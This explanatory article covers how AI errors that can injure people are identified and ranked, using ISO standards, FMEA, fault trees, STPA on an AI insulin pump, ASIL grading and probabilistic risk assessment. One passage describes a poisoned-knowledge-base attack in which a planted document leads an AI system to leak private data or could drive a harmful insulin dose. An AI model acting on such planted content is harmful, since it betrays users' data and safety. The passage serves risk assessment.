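# AI errors that can injure people: how they are found and ranked by severity and likelihood

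## What a safety-critical error is and how risk is described

A safety-critical error is a wrong output from an automated system that can injure or kill someone. AI systems now steer cars, move robots among people and help set doses of medicine, and all of them are sometimes wrong. Manufacturers and regulators need to find the errors that can hurt people, judge how severe and how frequent the injuries would be, and decide what engineers should fix first. Much of the vocabulary for this work is older than modern AI and comes from safety engineering, particularly the standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes for road vehicles and medical devices. Red teams, people or programs that deliberately try to make a system fail, have added ideas from computer security.

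Whether an error is safety-critical depends on its consequences, not its size. If an image model labels a pedestrian as a lamp post while sorting a photo album, a picture ends up in the wrong folder. The same mistake in a moving car may kill someone. A car's sensors can misjudge the speed of a truck behind a concrete barrier by 40 km/h without affecting the drive, while an error of one metre in a cyclist's position can cause the car to hit the cyclist. An accuracy score that counts every mistake equally is therefore a poor guide to danger.

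Harm means physical injury or damage to a person's health, including death. ISO's vehicle standards limit the word to people in this way, as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (SOTIF is short for "safety of the intended functionality"). Under ISO's medical-device standard, ISO 14971 (2019), harm also includes damage to property and the environment. A hazard is a system state or source that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a car accelerating without a command.

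### From a wrong output to an injury

A car with automated braking drives into a low evening sun at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The glare is the triggering condition, an outside circumstance that exposes a weakness in the system. The camera model then gives a wrong output, showing an empty road although a woman is on the crossing ahead. The planning software keeps the speed constant, and the missing brake command is the unsafe action. Putze and colleagues note that omissions like this one make up an important share of hazardous behaviour. The same omission would hurt nobody on an empty crossing, but the woman in the car's path makes this a hazardous situation, meaning that the hazard can now reach a person. (The term in the vehicle standards is "hazardous event".) If nothing intervenes, the car hits the woman and injures her.

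Exposure affects whether an unsafe action leads to a hazardous situation. It is how often the system is in a situation where the error would matter, which here means how often someone is on the road ahead. That is almost never on a motorway, but it may be many times an hour outside a school. Controllability affects whether the hazardous situation leads to harm. It is how able a driver, operator or bystander is to avert the harm once the error has begun. For example, the driver may brake or a pedestrian may jump back. If the car is driverless, the pedestrian is the only person who can react. Putze and colleagues argue that the definition of controllability, which covers only people's reactions, should also count what the automated system does to avoid the harm.

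Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. The Johner Institute, a firm that advises medical device makers, warns against severity classes with names such as "potentially fatal", because they mix probability into what should be a measure of the injury alone.

How long an error lasts can determine whether someone is injured and how severely. Suppose the camera could first pick out the woman at 60 metres and the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. From 15 metres per second, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so the model can miss her for roughly three seconds, or 30 frames at ten frames a second, and the car will still stop in time. If the model misses her until she is 10 metres away, the car hits her at about 8 metres per second (29 km/h). If the miss lasts a third of a second longer, until she is 5 metres away, the car hits her at about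 12 metres per second (43 km/h). A single missed frame while she is still far away does no harm. The share of frames with an error is therefore a much weaker measure of danger than how long a run of errors lasts and when it occurs.

Practitioners do not always agree on which link in such a chain to call the "hazard". The Johner Institute gives the example of software that displays the wrong medication because of a bug. The bug, the display and the medication all fit ISO's definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm", so the institute reserves the word for the last link before the hazardous situation. Putze and colleagues found a similar problem in the vehicle standard, where ISO defines a hazard in terms of "hazardous behaviour" but never defines that term. They propose building the whole set of definitions up from harm instead. The choice of link matters because two analysts who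 assign probabilities to different links will report different numbers for the same danger.

### Four origins of a dangerous action

The missing brake command could have had a cause other than glare, such as a broken part, a use the system's maker did not intend, or interference by an attacker. The injury could be the same in each case, but each cause needs its own estimate of likelihood. Likelihood is how often the harm is expected, and it must be stated per use, per hour, per mile or per year. For a car that averages 30 miles an hour, one error per million miles is one error per 33,000 hours, approximately. Civil aviation measures likelihood per hour, and Putze and colleagues cite its target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours.

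Component failures are the easiest to count. ISO's guidance on the medical-device standard (2020) calls them random faults, which typically have physical or chemical causes such as corrosion, thermal stress and wear. Engineers can estimate a part's failure rate by running many copies and counting how many fail. Software bugs are what ISO calls systematic faults, which are mistakes in design or manufacture that cause a failure whenever a certain combination of inputs occurs. There is no agreed method for quantifying these faults, and ISO advises manufacturers to focus on preventing them rather than on estimating their risk. When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, a manufacturer can judge the risk by severity alone.

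In the glare example, the camera, chip and code all work as their makers built them, but the output is still dangerous. This is a performance limitation. ISO (2022), in its vehicle standard ISO 21448, calls it a "performance insufficiency" and considers the problem especially relevant to machine learning. Such a limitation can cause a false detection as well as a missed pedestrian. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The likelihood of a performance limitation depends on how often the triggering condition occurs and how often the system then fails. A failure rate per hour from a test bench does not measure how often the condition occurs, because that depends on the world outside the car. The same model may be safe in a cloudy city and dangerous in one where the main road runs due west. Estimates therefore hold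 only for a stated operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers designed the system.

The frequency of a triggering condition, such as glare, is easy to confuse with exposure, such as a person being on the crossing. Putze and colleagues observe that the figures in the vehicle standard show the frequency of triggering conditions as a fourth factor in risk, alongside severity, exposure and controllability, although ISO does not formally define it.

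ISO separates foreseeable misuse into two kinds. Direct misuse helps to cause the dangerous action, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse lowers controllability or raises severity without making the system's errors more frequent. A driver who falls asleep while an assistance system steers lowers controllability, because nobody is left to correct the errors, and a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt raises severity. Estimates of misuse have to come from watching people, in usability tests or in actual use. These estimates can go out of date, because a system that rarely fails gives users reason to be confident, and ISO notes that overconfidence in a system's performance is a cause of misuse.

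None of these estimates apply to deliberate attacks. ISO excludes attacks from ISO 21448 and refers manufacturers to a separate cybersecurity standard. Suppose a car fails only when three independent conditions coincide, each with a probability of one in a thousand. By chance, that happens once in a billion occasions, but the low probability offers no protection against an attacker who knows the three conditions and can arrange them all. Analysts therefore assess exploitability, which is how easily an attacker could cause the failure in real conditions. It depends on the access, skill and equipment the attack requires. How often anyone will try is a separate question, and past accident rates are little help in answering it.

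### The probability of harm as a product

Medical-device makers split the probability of harm into P1, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2, the probability that the situation then causes harm. Agarwal (2021), in *Avoiding ISO 14971 Mistakes*, explains the split with a glucose sensor that controls an insulin pump. If the sensor malfunctions, the pump may deliver too much insulin, and the patient's blood sugar may fall dangerously low. Agarwal counts the malfunction as the trigger and the low blood sugar as the hazardous situation, which may not injure the patient.

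With illustrative numbers, let the hazardous situation arise once in 10,000 uses, and let one such episode in 50 end in injury, because most patients notice the symptoms and eat something sweet. Then

P1 × P2 = 1/10,000 × 1/50 = 1/500,000,

or two in a million per use. At a million uses a year, the manufacturer should expect two injuries a year.

The split guards against mistaking the probability of a failure for the probability of harm. If the sensor drifts in one use in 1,000, and only a tenth of these drifts lead to low blood sugar, an analyst who enters the probability of drift as the probability of harm will overstate the risk by a factor of 500. Agarwal often finds this mistake in the industry, where engineers take failure probabilities from their analysis of parts and treat them as probabilities of injury.

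P1 is often the product of several probabilities. ISO gives the example of an insulated wire inside a medical device: the insulation cracks, the crack exposes the wire, the user switches the device on, the wire carries line voltage, and the user opens the protective cover. Multiplying the probabilities of these events gives P1 if the events are independent. Events in traffic are often dependent. Suppose a person is on the road ahead in 1% of driving minutes and low sun dazzles the camera in 2%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.02% of minutes. But low sun comes at the hours when people walk to work and school, and if pedestrians are three times as common as usual then, the two coincide in 0.06% of minutes. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks for Automated Driving System Safety* (2023) lists dependencies among triggering conditions, and between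 those conditions and the traffic scenario, as an unsolved difficulty.

Some practitioners reject the split. In *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), a discussion on a forum for regulatory-affairs professionals, O'Leary called it "pedagogical and not practical" and pointed out that it appears in an annex that creates no requirements. He has a point about the arithmetic. If P1 in the insulin example is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the estimate of two injuries a year could be anything from 0.2 to 20, and a single figure hides that range. The split is still useful for distinguishing the steps that lead to an injury, even when nobody can estimate their probabilities with confidence.

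### What an average conceals, and what remains

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. "Two injuries a year" gives only the probability. Suppose that of every 1,000 episodes of low blood sugar, 19 end in a minor injury and one in death. The rate of harm is still one in 50, but the 100 episodes in a year now cause an average of 1.9 minor injuries and 0.1 deaths, or one death a decade. A rival pump whose 20 injuries per 1,000 episodes are all minor has the same average of two injuries a year. A manufacturer can distinguish the two pumps by estimating P2, the probability that an episode leads to harm, separately for each class of severity.

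A risk of death may take a long time to show up in use. If a pump causes deaths independently at an average of 0.1 a year, about nine years in ten will pass without one, so a few years without a death are not enough to tell a deadly pump from a harmless one. Combining all harms into a single score doesn't help either, because someone has to decide how many minor injuries count as much as one death, and no measurement can settle that.

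Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has put safety measures in place. An alarm that prevents nine in ten of the low-sugar episodes would cut P1 to one in 100,000 and the expected injuries to 0.2 a year. Those 0.2 injuries are residual risk, but there may be more. If the alarm works by halting the insulin, it will sometimes do so wrongly and leave the patient with high blood sugar, and the manufacturer must count that new risk too. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the level, and whether a particular patient should accept the residual risk depends on the benefit of the treatment. For vehicles, ISO calls a risk unreasonable when society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in its context. A carmaker might turn that into a number by deriving a tolerable rate of accidents per kilometre from traffic statistics.

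The numbers in these examples are invented. Real ones have to come from several kinds of evidence, each covering a different part of the chain. Analysis before use identifies hazards and how they could arise, but it supplies few frequencies. Accident investigations can reconstruct a whole chain, one case at a time. Injury reports show which harms occur, but usually not the number of uses, which is needed to calculate a rate. Fleet statistics do give rates, but it takes a great many miles of driving to learn much about deaths from them. Experiments that provoke failures measure how often a system goes wrong once a condition is present, but not how often the condition occurs on the road. Analysts estimate exposure from recordings of ordinary driving. Putze and colleagues describe work by de Gelder and colleagues that took exposure from experienced drivers on a set route and estimated severity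 and controllability in simulation. Putze and colleagues object that exposure cannot be independent of the automated system. People combine these inputs into a ranking, and researchers can test whether different raters agree and whether the dangers they rank highest are the ones that go on to injure people.

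## Finding hazards by analysis before a system is used

Before a product is used, engineers have no accidents involving it to learn from, so they must analyze how it could injure someone. They can start with the parts and ask how each might fail, or start with an injury and ask what could lead to it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, trace the early methods for this kind of analysis to military technology in the 1940s and the Apollo missions.

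The example is again an insulin pump controlled by a glucose sensor, this time with a learned model that calculates the doses. The sensor takes a reading every few minutes, and the patient, who has type 1 diabetes, announces each meal on a phone because insulin acts too slowly for the controller to wait until glucose rises. Rismani and colleagues studied a system of this kind that researchers in Canada are developing with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves its choices by trial and reward. Patients have already used automated dosing. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis spent 52.8% of the time in the target glucose range with a fully automated system, compared with 37.7% on conventional treatment.

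The greatest short-term risk of an artificial pancreas is low blood sugar, according to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*. The controller can stop the pump, but it cannot remove insulin that is already under the skin. In *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016) say that rapid-acting insulin has its peak effect roughly 90 minutes after infusion and may act for up to eight hours. If the controller gives too much insulin at dinner, it can therefore injure the person hours later, while they are asleep.

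### Starting from the parts

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a system, how each part can fail, what would follow and what might prevent the failure. Most of the faults and safeguards in the example below come from Blauw and colleagues.

| Part | How it can fail | What follows | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensor | Reads far too high | Too much insulin, low blood sugar | A second sensor |
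| Glucose sensor | Reads too low for 15 to 30 minutes because the sleeper is lying on it | Too little insulin, high blood sugar | Software that detects implausible readings |
| Radio link | Loses the sensor's signal | The controller has no current reading | Return to a preset background dose after 10 to 20 minutes |
| Infusion tube | Kinks or leaks | Less insulin reaches the body | An alarm when a dose has no visible effect |
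| Pump software | Does not confirm a completed dose | The controller undercounts the insulin in the body and gives more | A query to the pump, and a cap on the total dose |
| Dosing model | Calculates a wrong dose | Too much or too little insulin | Limits on each dose |

A sensor's average accuracy is a poor guide to the hazard in the first row. Blauw and colleagues consider an average error of around 12% acceptable for automated control, but occasional large errors a problem. If the true glucose level is 3.6 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), the person already has low blood sugar (below 3.9). A sensor that reads 40% too high will show 5.0, a normal value, and the controller will continue dosing. Sensors are also less accurate at low glucose levels, where this error does the most harm.

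FMEA teams usually also score each row and combine the scores into a risk number. But the dosing model's row, "Calculates a wrong dose", identifies the danger without giving any idea of when it would occur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that this weakness is inherent in the method. Engineers developed FMEA for random hardware faults, whereas a learned model's mistakes are systematic, and its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf concludes that FMEA is unsuitable for AI-based systems as a whole but can still be used for the hardware layer of a broader assessment. The table supports this conclusion, since its rows on the sensor, the tube and the pump are informative.

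Fault tree analysis works backwards from one unwanted event, such as a dangerous overdose during the night. An OR gate in the tree joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins events that must coincide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor reads 40% too high on one night in 1,000, and that a low-glucose alarm fails in one test out of 50. An overdose by this route needs both:

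1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000 per night.

Suppose also that the pump repeats a dose on one night in 100,000 and that the dose cap fails one time in 100. That branch has a probability of one in 10 million. The probabilities of rare events at an OR gate approximately add, so the total is still about one in 50,000, and improving the pump would hardly lower it.

Multiplying the probabilities can again give the wrong result if the events are dependent. If the alarm uses the same sensor, it will fail to sound on almost every night when the sensor reads too high, and the probability of an overdose will approach one in 1,000, fifty times the first estimate. A fault tree helps a reviewer notice this dependence because the sensor appears under both branches of the AND gate. A second sensor would remove the dependence, but Blauw and colleagues found no agreement on whether safety requires one, partly because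 wearing two is impractical.

### Starting from the control of the system

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous commands, whether or not a part has broken. Nancy Leveson proposed the underlying theory of accidents in the early 2000s, treating safety as a product of how people, machines and organisations interact, and later developed the method with Thomas. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), which applies STPA to a neural-network controller, lists design errors, bad interactions between components, human decisions and management failures as what the method covers in addition to broken parts.

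Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. For the insulin algorithm, Rismani and colleagues listed four losses: death or injury of the patient, reduced quality of life, lost efficiency and lost money. Only the first is a physical safety loss. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) lists two hazards for such devices, too much insulin and too little. In STPA, a condition is a hazard if it would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, so too much insulin counts even if most patients would wake up and correct it by eating sugar.

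Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. In the example, a doctor sets the dose limits, the patient announces meals, the model commands the pump, and the sensor and pump report back to the model. Every controller, human or machine, acts on an internal picture of the thing it controls, and that picture can be wrong. For example, the model may misjudge "insulin on board", meaning insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not finished acting, and the patient may be mistaken about whether the phone has registered the meal.

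Drawing the diagram requires inside knowledge of the system. For the insulin case in *From Silos to Systems*, the lead author met with two reinforcement-learning researchers every month for eight months. The roles in a diagram may also change depending on how the system is used. In another case in the study, a program warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, and the doctors decide how to respond. If a hospital requires its doctors to follow the alarm, the program in effect becomes the controller.

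The analysts then consider four ways each command in the diagram could be unsafe. For the command to give insulin, they might identify the following.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pump gives no extra insulin while glucose climbs after a meal | Too little insulin |
| Given when harmful | The pump gives a dose while glucose is falling and earlier insulin is still acting | Too much insulin |
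| Wrong timing or order | The pump gives the meal dose two hours late, so it peaks after the body has absorbed the meal | Too little insulin, then too much |
| Wrong duration | The pump keeps up a raised infusion rate after glucose has returned to normal | Too much insulin |

A full entry states which controller acts, what it does and in what circumstances, because the same dose can save a patient at one moment and harm the patient at another. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* expresses these circumstances as formulas that a computer can check. One of its rules is

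(BG > BGT, BG′ > 0, IOB′ < 0, IOB < β₁), decrease insulin ↦ too little insulin.

BG is blood glucose, BGT is its target, IOB is insulin on board, β₁ is a threshold, and a prime marks a rate of change. Under this rule, the controller must not cut the insulin dose when glucose is above target and rising while insulin on board is low and falling. A monitoring program can check the learned model's commands against such a rule without access to the model's internals.

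At this stage analysts list unsafe commands without asking why they would occur or whether a safeguard already exists. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to the most advanced general AI models, followed the same rule and found several unsafe actions for every command it examined. The lists therefore grow long, and the inclusion of a danger is not evidence that it is likely.

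### A meal announced twice

In the last step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which describe what could cause each unsafe command. Suppose the patient announces a snack with 30 grams of carbohydrate. The phone is slow and shows no confirmation, so the patient announces the snack again. If this patient needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, the model will order three units for each announcement, or six in all. If each unit lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, the three surplus units will bring a patient who started at 8 mmol/L down to about 2 mmol/L, well into the dangerous range.

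Every part in this scenario works as its makers specified. The phone transmits what the patient entered, the model calculates the right dose for 60 grams, and the pump delivers it. A cap on single doses would not help, because six units is an ordinary amount for a dinner. An FMEA, which lists how each part can break, has no obvious row for this problem. Analysts using STPA find it by examining the control structure. They ask what the patient believes about the controller, what meal data the controller is using, and which feedback could correct an error in either. To prevent the problem, the phone could confirm each meal at once and ask the patient to verify a second, similar meal entered within half an hour.

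The dose limits themselves are a real case of the same type. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* reports that limits on automatic delivery often leave glucose too high during illness or after fatty meals. Patients then add correction doses by hand, and may overcorrect and cause low blood sugar. Even when the limit works as intended, it reduces one risk but creates the conditions for another.

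Analysts should also consider the hours when the controller is off. In the dialysis trial, the only episode of severe low blood sugar in the automated-treatment period occurred while the algorithm was not running. One episode is not enough to establish a cause, but it supports the demand by Blauw and colleagues that patients always be able to tell whether automatic control is active.

Rismani and colleagues found that the standard STPA steps for identifying unsafe actions needed little change, but they added a type of loss scenario for AI in which the system changes after its makers have analysed it. In the insulin example, patients might learn over several months that the model gives too much insulin for pasta and begin announcing smaller portions. An update that corrects the model would then leave them with too little insulin.

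None of this shows how many more hazards STPA finds than FMEA. *From Silos to Systems* reports three case studies, all carried out by its lead author, who checked the results against the literature and with experts. This shows that one trained analyst can apply the method to AI systems. Measuring its advantage would require giving two separate teams the same pump and the same working time, having one use FMEA and the other STPA, and comparing their lists of hazards. There is reason to expect some overlap, because the review by Blauw and colleagues goes through the device component by component and still includes forgotten meal announcements, wrong carbohydrate estimates and patients who eat something other than what they announced. Experienced people can add human errors to a table of parts if they think of them, but STPA has the advantage that its questions prompt them to look for such errors.

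### Triggering conditions and gaps in the data

ISO 21448, the vehicle standard on performance limitations, organises the search for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system behaves safely in them. Engineers test the known safe scenarios to confirm that they are safe. They reduce the known unsafe ones by improving the system or by narrowing its operational design domain, for example by forbidding use in heavy rain. Some unknown scenarios are also safe, but engineers cannot tell which until they find them. Unknown unsafe scenarios are the most difficult, because nobody can fix or forbid a situation that nobody has thought of. Engineers try to discover as many of these as they can, and must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

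Much of this work is a search for triggering conditions. An analyst can start with a known weakness, such as a camera that performs poorly in strong contrast, and list the circumstances that would expose it, like low sun, tunnel exits or headlights on a wet road. An analyst can also start with a catalogue of weather, road types and road users, and consider whether the system could misread each one.

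The same search works for the insulin controller, although the standard covers only vehicles. Exercise is a triggering condition. Blauw and colleagues cite a trial with 12 adolescents and a simulation with 100 virtual patients that both linked unannounced exercise to low blood sugar. The sensor may be accurate and the dose right for a body at rest, but when the patient starts running, glucose falls, and the controller cannot withdraw the insulin it has already given. A heart-rate sensor would let the controller react during the run, but only an announcement well in advance would let it cut the dose in time. The patient may forget to announce a run, or may announce one and then decide not to go.

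Hazards can also depend on combinations of conditions, which soon become too numerous for people to review. Ten conditions that can each take five values produce 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, complete scenarios. Checking every pair of values is manageable, since there are 45 pairs of conditions with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total, but there are 15,000 triples. A team that checks every pair can still miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in pale clothes are all present. Simulation programs can search many more combinations than a meeting of experts can, but only those the simulator can represent.

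Some weaknesses in a learned model come from its training data. The specification ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, therefore extends safety analysis to the data sets and to the period after release. Analysts have to ask which conditions are missing or mislabeled in the data, as well as which ones the finished system handles badly. If a pedestrian detector's training images include few wheelchair users, inspecting its code will not reveal the gap. The insulin controller would have a similar gap if its developers trained it on adults and sold it for teenagers, because the body's response to insulin varies between patients and changes over time.

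The inputs can also change once the product is in use. New types of scooter may appear on the roads, or a manufacturer may replace a glucose sensor with one whose errors follow a different pattern. Even though the model is unchanged, the evidence for its safety came from different inputs. Monitoring can detect these changes, and engineers must then decide whether to retrain the model, restrict its use or repeat the analysis.

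### General AI models

An insulin controller has one task, so analysts can at least list its commands. A general model such as a chatbot may write a poem for one person and answer a question about insulin doses for the next. Khlaaf argues that without a stated field of use, a general model has too many possible applications for its risks to be assessed. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and never a "generic" vehicle.

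Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. Assessors first choose an application, such as health care, and then consider four other categories: the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. Each hazard gets an entry with a field for every category. In one sample entry, the application is human health, the person involved is the end user, and the route is the training data. The data represent some groups of patients poorly, so a skin-cancer classifier may misclassify a cancer as benign when a doctor uses it on darker skin. In another entry, a faulty calculation in an automated car produces an invalid speed limit ("not a number"), which could cause uncontrolled acceleration. The template also has fields for severity and frequency, but Khlaaf does not specify how to estimate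 frequency.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method well established in nuclear power and spaceflight. Probabilistic risk assessment traces the sequences of events that lead to an accident and calculates how probable each sequence is. Nuclear engineers can often use measured failure rates for pumps and valves, but a neural network has no such parts with known rates, so the paper has assessors choose broad bands instead of exact figures. Its nine likelihood levels run from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion, and its six severity levels end in global catastrophe.

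Assessors can look for hazards by working through a catalogue with four branches: the model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world, and the areas of life it could damage. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* lists "physical actuation" among the capabilities and "bodily structure" among the areas of damage, so an assessor can work out how a robot's arm might injure someone by starting from either the capability or the injury. The method also includes looking for harms that a model could cause by doing something well, which a search for malfunctions would miss.

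Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate a path to harm with a poisoned knowledge base. In their example, an attacker plants a document in the collection that an AI system consults. The system retrieves it while answering a routine question, and the false content leads the system to send private data to an outsider. If the collection held dosing guidelines, a planted document could lead to a patient taking too much insulin.

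Assessors estimate such a chain step by step, with each probability conditional on the step before. Suppose people ask a chatbot how much insulin to take. With invented figures, let it name a dose in half of the cases, let one dose in 100 be dangerously high, and let one such dose in 50 injure the person who asked. Then

P(injury) = 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1/10,000 per question.

If people ask 100,000 such questions a year, the expected number of injuries is ten, and the probability of at least one is above 99.99%. An assessor could therefore place the same danger near the middle of the likelihood scale when rating a single question, or at the top when rating a whole year. Wisakanto and colleagues require a stated time frame, which removes part of this ambiguity. The assessor must still specify whether the event is one injury or ten, and a severity scale that extends to global catastrophe has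 few levels to distinguish the two.

Their method deliberately favors breadth over depth, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Specialists who reviewed the method liked the way it breaks scenarios into steps, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. This feedback is opinion, and the method is a spreadsheet tool in early testing. Future studies will need to test whether different teams find the same hazards with it, and whether they find more hazards than they would without it.

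### Why the list is never complete

Analysis can show that an injury is possible and how it might happen, but analysts cannot prove that a list of hazards is complete or tell from its length how many are missing. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that no one can list every way AI could cause harm. They recommend adding hazards from incident databases and from language models, with people checking the models' suggestions.

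Two independent teams can give a rough indication. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards in the insulin system, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of everything there is to find, the total is about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists together contain 25 different hazards, so about five remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals in a first catch and counting how many marked animals appear in a second. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will have read the same standards and will notice the same obvious dangers. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so five is better read as a minimum. The teams must also agree on what counts as one hazard,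 since one team may record "sensor error" while the other lists drift, pressure and poor calibration separately.

Safety engineers say that nobody should rely on analysis alone. Failure searches in simulation can try combinations that no expert considered, and monitoring after release can catch hazards that both methods missed. ISO 21448 provides for such monitoring, and Blauw and colleagues want the artificial pancreas studied in uncontrolled daily life as well as under supervision. This approach is reasonable, but monitoring reveals a hazard only after someone has encountered it. If a hazard arises independently once in 100,000 patient-days, a 95% chance of seeing it even once requires about 300,000 patient-days, or about ten months with a thousand patients.

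Someone must also recognise the hazard when it arises. If a patient announces the same meal twice, the pump's log will show two ordinary doses for two ordinary meals, so an engineer can learn what happened only by asking the patient what they ate.

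## Turning a hazard into a severity and likelihood rank

A hazard analysis can list a hundred ways a product could hurt someone, and engineers cannot work on all of them at once. They therefore rank the hazards, usually by combining a severity class with one or more likelihood classes. The main schemes are fairly similar on severity but differ on likelihood, so the same error can rank at the top of one and in the middle of another.

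### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a procedure from ISO 26262, the vehicle standard on malfunctions. Analysts pair a malfunction with a driving situation and give the resulting hazardous event three ratings.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avert the harm |
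| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more, or 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive, or over 10% of driving time | (no such class) |

Each rating also has a class 0, used for example when an event injures nobody. An event rated 0 on any of the three is excluded from the scheme. The frequencies and percentages are non-binding guidance for the manufacturer.

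The standard gives the result in a table of 36 cells. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, shows that adding the three class numbers gives the same answer. A sum of 10 means Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest grade, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum means QM ("quality management"), which requires only the maker's ordinary quality processes. Of the 36 combinations, 18 are rated QM and one is rated D.

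Suppose a software fault deletes a pedestrian from the car's list of obstacles after the camera has detected her correctly. (A camera that fails to see her in glare would fall under ISO 21448 instead.)

| Event | S | E | C | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car at city speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The same car with an attentive driver | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Slow contact while parking | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |

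At 50 km/h the collision may kill the pedestrian, and a city car has people ahead of it on almost every drive. Without a driver, only the pedestrian can avoid the collision, and many people would not get out of the way in time. An attentive driver would usually brake, which lowers the controllability rating from C3 to C2 and the grade from D to C. In the parking case, the car is barely moving and bruises someone's leg. If the analysts assume a toddler is behind the car instead, the severity rises to S3 and the grade to D, although the fault and speed are the same.

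The analysts assume that the fault has occurred, so the three ratings don't measure how often it does. The grade then determines how hard the engineers must work to make the fault rare. At level D, the standard's target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, but it has no numerical target for software bugs.

There is some logic to adding class numbers. Krisper describes the three scales as logarithmic, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. Moving from E3 to E4 makes the situation roughly ten times as common, and moving from C1 to C2 makes a failed rescue roughly ten times as common, so it is reasonable for each to add one point. Severity has no natural unit, but the standard also gives it one point per class. In effect, this makes a value judgement, not stated in the table, that a probable death is about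 ten times as bad as a severe injury that the victim will probably survive.

Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case from ASIL D to ASIL C halves the development effort, which gives a company a motive to argue about the classes. Exposure is the most open to argument because analysts may count either occasions or time. A car might drive for an hour a day and spend 20 seconds of it on railway crossings. It meets a crossing on almost every drive, which is E4, but it spends only 0.6% of its driving time there, which is E2. For a fatal and uncontrollable event, E4 leads to ASIL D and E2 leads to ASIL B.

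### When people do not react as expected

Controllability is a prediction about human behaviour, and a wrong prediction can put a deadly hazard in too low a class. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software with no machine learning. It relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor's reading indicated that the nose was too high. False readings set off MCAS before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

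Aviation analysts include the crew's expected reaction in the severity class instead of rating controllability separately. That class limits how often the failure may occur, to about once in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure condition, once in 10 million for a "hazardous" one and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reports that Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the resulting movement at once, pull back on the control column and correct the trim, and that they could switch off the trim motor if necessary.

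Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the surface on the tail that MCAS controlled. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the same false reading also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to interpret several alarms at once. The safety board found that the crews did not react as Boeing had assumed. Indonesia's accident investigators reached a similar conclusion in their 2019 final report on the first crash, and added that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines.

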